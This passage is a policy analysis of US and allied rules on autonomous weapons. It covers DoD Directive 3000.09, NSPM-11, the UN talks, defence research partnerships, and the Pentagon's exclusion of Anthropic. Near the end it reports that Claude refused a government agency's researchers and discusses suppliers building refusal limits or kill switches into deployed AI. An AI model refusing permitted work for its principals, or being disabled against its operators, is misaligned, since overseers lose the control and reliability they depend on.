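The directive calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It also requires monitoring after weapons are fielded, to identify when new conditions call for more tests. In the 2012 version, these measures were meant to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, whereas in the 2023 version they are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original, calls this a softer requirement (Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*). It is also more realistic, since no number of test flights can rule out failure, but the directive does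 not define how much confidence is sufficient.

A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The limit on area was added in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds on time and place. Without a link, the weapon can only end the engagement, and even that can fail if its computed position is wrong.

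The directive sets out a review procedure and does not ban any category of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, said so when the revision came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not specify what is appropriate or who decides. The organisation also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review.

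The full 2023 definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. Human Rights Watch's warning that the definition might leave out harm to civilians near a lawful target is therefore only partly justified.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, so a waiver can remove the senior officials' check that a legal review has taken place. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out the legal review. A bill in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

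### The missing rule for lost communications

The Department of Defense's earlier directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen.

The 2023 directive contains neither this rule nor an equivalent. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of failure, as one possible cause.

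The practical change is smaller than it first appears. The 2012 rule already allowed a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link, provided it had senior approval. Such a weapon still needs that approval today, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously.

The current rule no longer explicitly requires developers to design semi-autonomous weapons so that losing the link cannot make them autonomous. Its exemption depends on how the weapon is intended to work, so if a software fault made it select its own targets after losing contact, only the general requirements to minimise failures would apply.

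Supervised weapons raise a similar problem. Since 2023, the armed services have been able to put supervised autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles without senior review, if the weapons are there to defend the vehicles against equipment such as missiles. A weapon counts as supervised if it is designed to let an operator intervene, so it still counts when jamming cuts the operator off and nobody is supervising it. The directive has no specific rule for this case, so only the general limits on time and area apply.

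### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review of it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for an update. The Pentagon may have issued a newer one without releasing it.

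The memorandum partly indicates what an update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. No person can monitor or correct a weapon while it is out of contact, so the update would have to establish whether an onboard monitor is enough. The memorandum's section on accountability is of little help, because it covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties but does not mention mistaken strikes.

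A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Hegseth, released by Senator Gallego's office (2026). He warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also raised a less familiar danger, that opponents might trick hastily fielded weapons into harming allies or local civilians so that host countries restrict American bases or overflights. He cites no such case, but the idea is plausible, since an opponent who can fool a detector may gain more from a scandal than from saving one vehicle. His six questions include whether the Pentagon has assessed this risk and whether allies know about autonomous weapons on their territory.

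Congress may write its own rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision intended to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A law would be more durable than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive by itself, but the committee's version could still change before a bill passes.

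Another concern is how closely the Pentagon follows its existing guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, as the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. However, under the directive, the armed services are meant to use monitoring to notice when a weapon needs new tests. The division that helps teach staff about these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

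### The targeting doctrine and the planned command

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, and approved the changes in April 2026 without announcing them. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". People need a working link to start or monitor an action remotely, so of these arrangements only complete autonomy suits a weapon that is out of contact.

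The same chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The revision also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true if the official was describing current systems and the chapter was describing possible future ones. The doctrine does not by itself approve any weapon.

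In September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He wants to test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). People near the fighting would bear part of the risk of combat tests.

The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create a command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to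 Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

### Positions of other governments and the Red Cross

Governments use different terms for the human role, and the differences matter most when a link fails. A person can exercise judgement before launch, while oversight and control usually continue afterwards.

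British defence policy from 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while related doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The doctrine's wording leaves room to argue that involvement before launch is enough in some contexts. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares these standards with American and NATO ones.

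The article on The Cove treats Australia's standard as still undecided. In 2019 Australia gave the UN talks a paper on a "system of control", in which people exercise control at many stages, from design and legal review to training and the order to attack. This is close to the argument that judgement made in advance can be enough. In 2023 Australia and the UK joined the United States and four other countries in proposing draft articles based on existing law.

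In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The characteristics of these weapons included being lethal, operating without human intervention throughout, and being impossible to stop once started. A drone with an expiry time might escape such a ban because it can stop itself, even though no person can stop it.

**Russia.** Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient, and it opposes a binding treaty.

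The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Distribution shift makes the behaviour of learned systems in denied environments hard to predict, so the ban on unpredictable weapons could affect many of them, depending on how negotiators define "unpredictable".

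### The UN talks in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Before the November review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine, where drones already continue attacks after losing their links,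 was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before. If both timetables hold, the American command will begin operating about a year before the experts finish.

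## Defence research partnerships and their oversight

Companies, universities and government laboratories often develop this kind of software together, years before anyone decides which aircraft or weapon will carry it. Their agreements settle who owns the software, who may publish and who keeps the test records. These terms limit what testers, lawyers and accident investigators can find out later.

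### Australia's research centre

Boeing's partner in the 2019 project was the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, based in Brisbane. The Australian Department of Defence (2018) launched it in May 2018. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, Defence chose the research field, the minister approved the plan and the funding, and the centre's board approved each project. A company led every project, and universities and public laboratories contributed research. The founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the manufacturer DefendTex, RMIT University and Defence's science agency. BAE also led one of the first three projects, which may have been a conflict of interest if members had a say in approving their own work.

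Australia's federal government committed up to A$50 million over seven years to the research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems, and Queensland matched it with A$50 million in cash and in-kind support. GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), the official record, describes the federal award as closed and non-competitive. By 2024 the centre had delivered 23 projects, six of them with money from the federal fund, according to Defence Connect. The centre lists eleven universities among its participants, as well as International Weapons Review, a firm that specialises in the legal review of weapons.

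The founding grant ended in June 2024, but the company still exists. The Queensland Government lists it under its present name in *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*. Stoago's *What does DEFENCE CRC TAS LIMITED do for the Australian Government?*, an automatic compilation of procurement records, lists new Defence contracts worth A$8.2 million in 2024 and A$4.8 million in 2025. If those records are complete, the company now relies partly on Defence contracts, which fell in value between those years and were all awarded by limited tender.

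Defence has meanwhile moved to a new model for research partnerships. In August 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) began looking for a partner to run the first of two planned Defence Research Centres. The first centre will study energy use in military operations. The announcement does not mention a successor centre for autonomy.

### The centre's ethics method

Staff of the centre helped to write the Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a report on managing ethical risk in military AI, based on a workshop with people from inside and outside Defence. It came out in February 2021, five months after Boeing reported the results of its project. The report summarises the subject as five questions. The right-hand column applies them to an aircraft that is out of contact.

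| Area | Question | For an aircraft without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the AI? | Who set its limits before launch? |
| Governance | How is it controlled? | What does it do when contact ends? |
| Trust | How can people trust it? | In which conditions has anyone measured its errors? |
| Law | How can people use it lawfully? | Which settings did the legal review cover? |
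| Traceability | How are its actions recorded? | Does the record survive if the aircraft does not? |

Project managers get three tools. A checklist prompts them to describe the military context, the decisions that the AI supports, its human operators and the ways people might misuse it. A risk matrix gives each ethical issue an action, a deadline and a responsible person. For projects above a certain level of risk, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which Defence can use in its legal review of a weapon.

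Teams use the matrix to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of leaving an issue alone. A detector that confuses ambulances with military trucks endangers patients even if the project meets every objective, so a team that followed the wording literally could rate a serious hazard as minor. The method is voluntary, and Defence describes the report as the views of workshop participants, not its official position.

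In a case study also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Athena AI, software that recognises objects in images and helps people make decisions about them. Four of the six researchers worked for the centre and one worked for Athena AI, so the paper is a useful worked example but not an independent assessment. Defence Connect reports that Athena AI has since attracted several million dollars in investment and military orders.

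Byrne (2026), in *Red Lines & AI Warfare*, cites Athena AI as an example of targeting software that Australia is developing with barely any public debate. Byrne objects that the government tells the United Nations that machines must never make life-and-death decisions, yet resists new legal rules. An ethics method used within a project cannot resolve that criticism, because it helps a team build a system carefully but does not settle whether the country should have it.

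### From research flights to the MQ-28

Boeing Australia ran two research projects at about the same time, but only the Autonomous Systems Platform Technology Project has a documented connection to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, the company's jet-powered drone. Queensland's government invested in the project, which flew three jets in formation in 2020. Defence Connect's *Boeing successfully completes autonomous flight test trifecta* reported that the project's technology was informing the Boeing Airpower Teaming System, which Australia renamed the MQ-28A Ghost Bat in 2022.

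The published accounts of the research centre's project, which covered detection and navigation in denied environments, do not mention the MQ-28 teaming aircraft. Queensland also helped to fund the centre (ASDNews, 2019), but this is not evidence of a link. There is no public evidence that the centre's algorithms are used on the aircraft, although engineers may well have carried ideas from one project to the other.

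In December 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced that an uncrewed MQ-28A had destroyed a target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The aircraft worked with a crewed E-7A Wedgetail radar plane. The team went from concept to firing in nine months, with support from the US Navy, the US Air Force and its research laboratory, and the missile's maker, Raytheon.

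The test shows that the aircraft can carry and fire a weapon. It does not support claims about operating without signals, because the department reports no jamming and an aircraft partnered with a radar plane would normally exchange data with it. The department also does not say which aircraft found the target or who authorised the launch, the two facts that would best show how much the software decided.

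### Agreements in the United States and Britain

American arrangements give the government a more direct role in the research. The Army Research Laboratory works with the University of Maryland and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, under a 2021 cooperative agreement worth up to $68 million. Under US law, the government uses such an agreement to support research for a public purpose and expects its staff to take a substantial part, whereas it uses a procurement contract to buy a product. Army scientists can therefore see problems as they arise, but they also become co-authors of work that other parts of the Army may have to judge.

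Howard University in Washington leads an institute on tactical autonomy for the Air Force, under a five-year, $90 million contract announced in 2023. The institute is a university affiliated research centre, a status the Pentagon gives to institutions it wants to rely on for a particular skill over many years. Howard was the first historically Black university to lead one. This long-term support helps researchers stay with a problem, but a university that has hired staff around one sponsor may find it hard to turn down that sponsor's next request.

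The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory have a separate agreement to share work on AI and autonomy, and in 2021 they demonstrated tools they had developed together. Each government can check the other's algorithms on its own data. Outsiders depend on what the laboratories release, because there are no company accounts or university theses to consult.

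### Test evidence and publication

In the Australian scheme, Defence reviewed the centre's performance every year, and an external evaluation was due in the second-to-last year of funding. Both measured the centre against its goals, but a centre can meet its goals for partnerships and demonstrations without anyone outside a project seeing how often a detector failed.

GrantConnect records no confidentiality requirement for the grant's outputs, yet no technical paper from the Boeing project appears to be public. The grant record covers only the agreement between the government and the centre. Each project had its own agreement with the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep results private. A sponsor that wants evidence to remain available after a project ends has to ask for it in the project agreement.

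If results must stay secret, independent testers with security clearance could see them in full and publish only the number of trials, the broad range of conditions and whether they accepted the developer's conclusions. Test methods are less sensitive than results. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for review, with publication "where appropriate" (White House).

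Defence-funded researchers sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as Liezenga and colleagues did when they reported poor detector scores. Australia's planned centres may publish fewer such papers because they will operate in secure research environments.

### Ownership of data and code

The company taking part generally owns the intellectual property from the Australian projects, and Defence gets a free licence to use it for research. On that wording, Defence could study a network but would need a further agreement to use it on operations. This arrangement gives companies a reason to invest but leaves universities with little say over what happens to their contribution.

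In American procurement, the government's rights to software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it can normally use and share the software without limit. If it paid for only part, it can usually share the software only for government purposes. If the development was privately funded, the government's rights are much narrower.

Machine learning makes ownership harder to divide. Suppose an army supplies 10,000 images, a university labels them and a company trains the network. Nobody can divide the resulting weights according to what each party contributed. If the company then goes bankrupt or changes sides in a dispute, the army may still have its images and a working copy of the network but lack the labels and training software needed to correct a fault. Agreements therefore have to cover the images, labels, weights and training code separately,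 and leave the independent test set with the testers.

### Foreign staff and students

Export controls cover knowledge as well as hardware. Under American rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Australia has adopted a similar rule, and since March 2025 it has been a crime to supply controlled military or dual-use technology to certain foreign citizens inside Australia without a permit. The law exempts people from Britain, the United States and other approved countries, so one doctoral student may be free to see a project's code while another needs a permit.

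Both countries exempt fundamental research, which broadly means research whose results the researchers intend to publish and share. A US university normally loses this exemption if it lets a sponsor restrict publication. A publication restriction in a contract can therefore determine who may join the project as well as what its members may publish.

The controls have loosened between close allies. In 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States, partners in the AUKUS security pact, removed many barriers to defence trade among themselves. Marine Link's *Greenroom Robotics Granted AUKUS Exemption for Autonomous Vessel Software* (2025) describes an Australian start-up that can now share information about its software for crewless boats with American and British defence contractors. The change is less welcome for researchers from other countries, because a university that wants to work within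 the pact has an incentive to choose staff by nationality.

### What university ethics committees review

University ethics committees mainly protect people who take part in studies. A team that trained a detector on public photographs of trucks might need no approval. If the team filmed volunteers trying to hide from the camera, a committee would check that the volunteers had consented and were unlikely to get hurt. It usually wouldn't consider whether the detector might later guide a weapon.

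US federal rules make this limit explicit by telling review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among a study's risks. The limit has a sensible purpose, since a board of medical and social researchers has no special skill in predicting wars and could use an unlimited remit to block any research it disliked. But it means that ethics approval is no evidence that anybody has considered a project's military use. A university that wants that use reviewed has to create a body to do it, with access to the sponsor's plans and the power to stop the work.

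### Responsibility after the handover

A research team, a manufacturer and an armed force may each handle the same neural network in turn, which makes it harder to tell who should have noticed a weakness.

The Australian assurance plan helps because a named contractor has to explain how it will meet legal and ethical requirements. The plan works best if it is started during the research. A plan written only for the final product may omit earlier failures, such as the network failing over snow, especially if the people who saw them have moved to other jobs. The company may also have retrained the network several times by then.

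A handover record could reduce the problem. It would list the training data, the conditions tested, the known failures and the uses the developers considered unsafe. The armed force would sign for it. If a drone later attacked an ambulance at dusk, investigators could check whether the researchers had tested at dusk, whether the manufacturer had passed on the result and whether the commander had seen it.

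### Whether researchers should take part

One of two disputes that shaped the debate in 2018 concerned KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university that had opened an AI research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would stop collaborating with KAIST until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Its president gave that assurance within days, and the researchers ended the boycott. Toby Walsh, who organised it, works at the University of New South Wales, which the Australian centre lists as a participant.

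The boycott was quick and took little effort, and it worked because universities depend on visitors, joint papers and reputation. It obtained a promise, but the centre stayed open and nobody outside gained a right to inspect its projects.

Thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find objects in drone video, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies continued the work on Maven, and Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

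Supporters of partnership can point to Maven, which continued with a different supplier after the first refused to carry on. They also argue that armed forces will use machine learning anyway, and that civilians are safer if people who understand its faults help build and test it. The Australian centre funded lawyers and ethicists alongside engineers, which a company working alone might not have done.

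Opponents reply that people could justify almost anything by saying "someone else will do it". A good researcher who refuses may at least delay a project or make it more expensive, and a public refusal shows legislators that experts are worried. Opponents also doubt that insiders stay independent, because an ethicist whose salary depends on a project can suggest improvements far more easily than recommend cancelling it.

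Much of the disagreement is about what a participant can change. A safety researcher who can see the test data, publish failures and delay a flight may prevent harm. If the partnership agreement allows none of these, the researcher mainly lends the project credibility. Researchers can check these terms before they sign, but nobody can know in advance whether a rival would have built the system anyway.

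### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that refuses a military customer's terms can now lose more than one contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, had a $200 million Pentagon contract that collapsed in a dispute over limits on the use of its model Claude, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude is a large language model that runs in data centres, not a detector on a small drone, but a supplier of such a detector could face the same demand.

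The Pentagon argues that commanders, unlike suppliers, answer to an elected government, and that people could die if a company's software blocked an order during an operation. Defenders of Anthropic's position can reply that the developer knows best where its model is unreliable, and that "all lawful uses" permits a great deal because US policy does not ban any category of autonomous weapon.

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of other contractors' defence work too. Anthropic challenged both in court, and the courts reached different conclusions.

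| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
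| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings are compatible because the laws differ. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before such an order, but considered the error harmless. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court did not dispute the Californian finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent.

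The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at a government agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

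That reasoning could extend beyond language models, since every supplier of a neural network has trained it. Suppose a company trains a detector to withhold its label when an image is unlike its training data. This is a safety feature if the Pentagon asked for it, but if the company added it without agreement, the Pentagon could argue that the software might fail to act when troops need it. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to document such limits and get them approved.

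Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that it raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*), but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. A Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

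### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this a ban on "kill switches". In its view, the policy settles who controls a deployed system but not what the government may lawfully do with it.

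The rule protects military forces, which may lose people if they lose their software in mid-operation. It could also delay a safety correction. If a supplier discovers that its detector labels ambulances as tanks, it must persuade the government before it can withdraw the network or send an update, so the contract should specify how quickly officials must answer. For an aircraft out of contact, the rule makes no difference until the aircraft returns.

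The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This also applies to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, highlights this test in its advice to suppliers. A single disagreement should not be enough under the memorandum's wording, but the memorandum does not specify how many would be. Agencies may terminate "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault.

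Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos when the memorandum came out, and that such an exception could cover it. The government may keep a supplier it has publicly rejected if it needs the product badly enough. This gives the strongest suppliers some bargaining power that a small drone company would lack.

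### What a partner can still refuse

The room for refusal depends on who is refusing and when.

| Choice | Is it still possible? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A company does not bid | Yes, nothing in NSPM-11 obliges it to | Lost income |
| A company asks for limits on use in the contract | Yes, but the Pentagon can reject them | Possible exclusion from other defence work |
| A company builds a technical limit into the software | Yes, if the government knows of it and accepts it | Delay while both sides agree on it |
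| A company disables the software after delivery | No, unless the government approves | Loss of contracts |
| A university declines secret or restricted work | Yes | Lost funding and fewer military contacts |
| A researcher declines to join a project | Usually | Possibly a job or a degree topic |

Companies have the most freedom to refuse terms before they sign a contract. Even then, the Anthropic ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from work for other defence contractors because it refused a term, so a company that sells mainly to those contractors may have little choice. NSPM-11's ban on disabling software names commercial entities, so it does not directly cover universities, but it would cover a start-up that sells the results of university research.

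Australian companies have a stronger formal position, because they own what they develop with the centre and Defence's free licence covers only research. A company could therefore decline to supply a detector for a weapon that chooses its own targets, though it may find it hard to refuse if Defence is its only large customer.

A developer can also limit its claims to what its tests support. It can deliver a detector with a written statement that the tests covered daylight and bare ground, that nobody tried it over snow, and that its error rate without satellite navigation is unknown. A commander could still use the detector in a snowstorm, but would be taking a documented risk.
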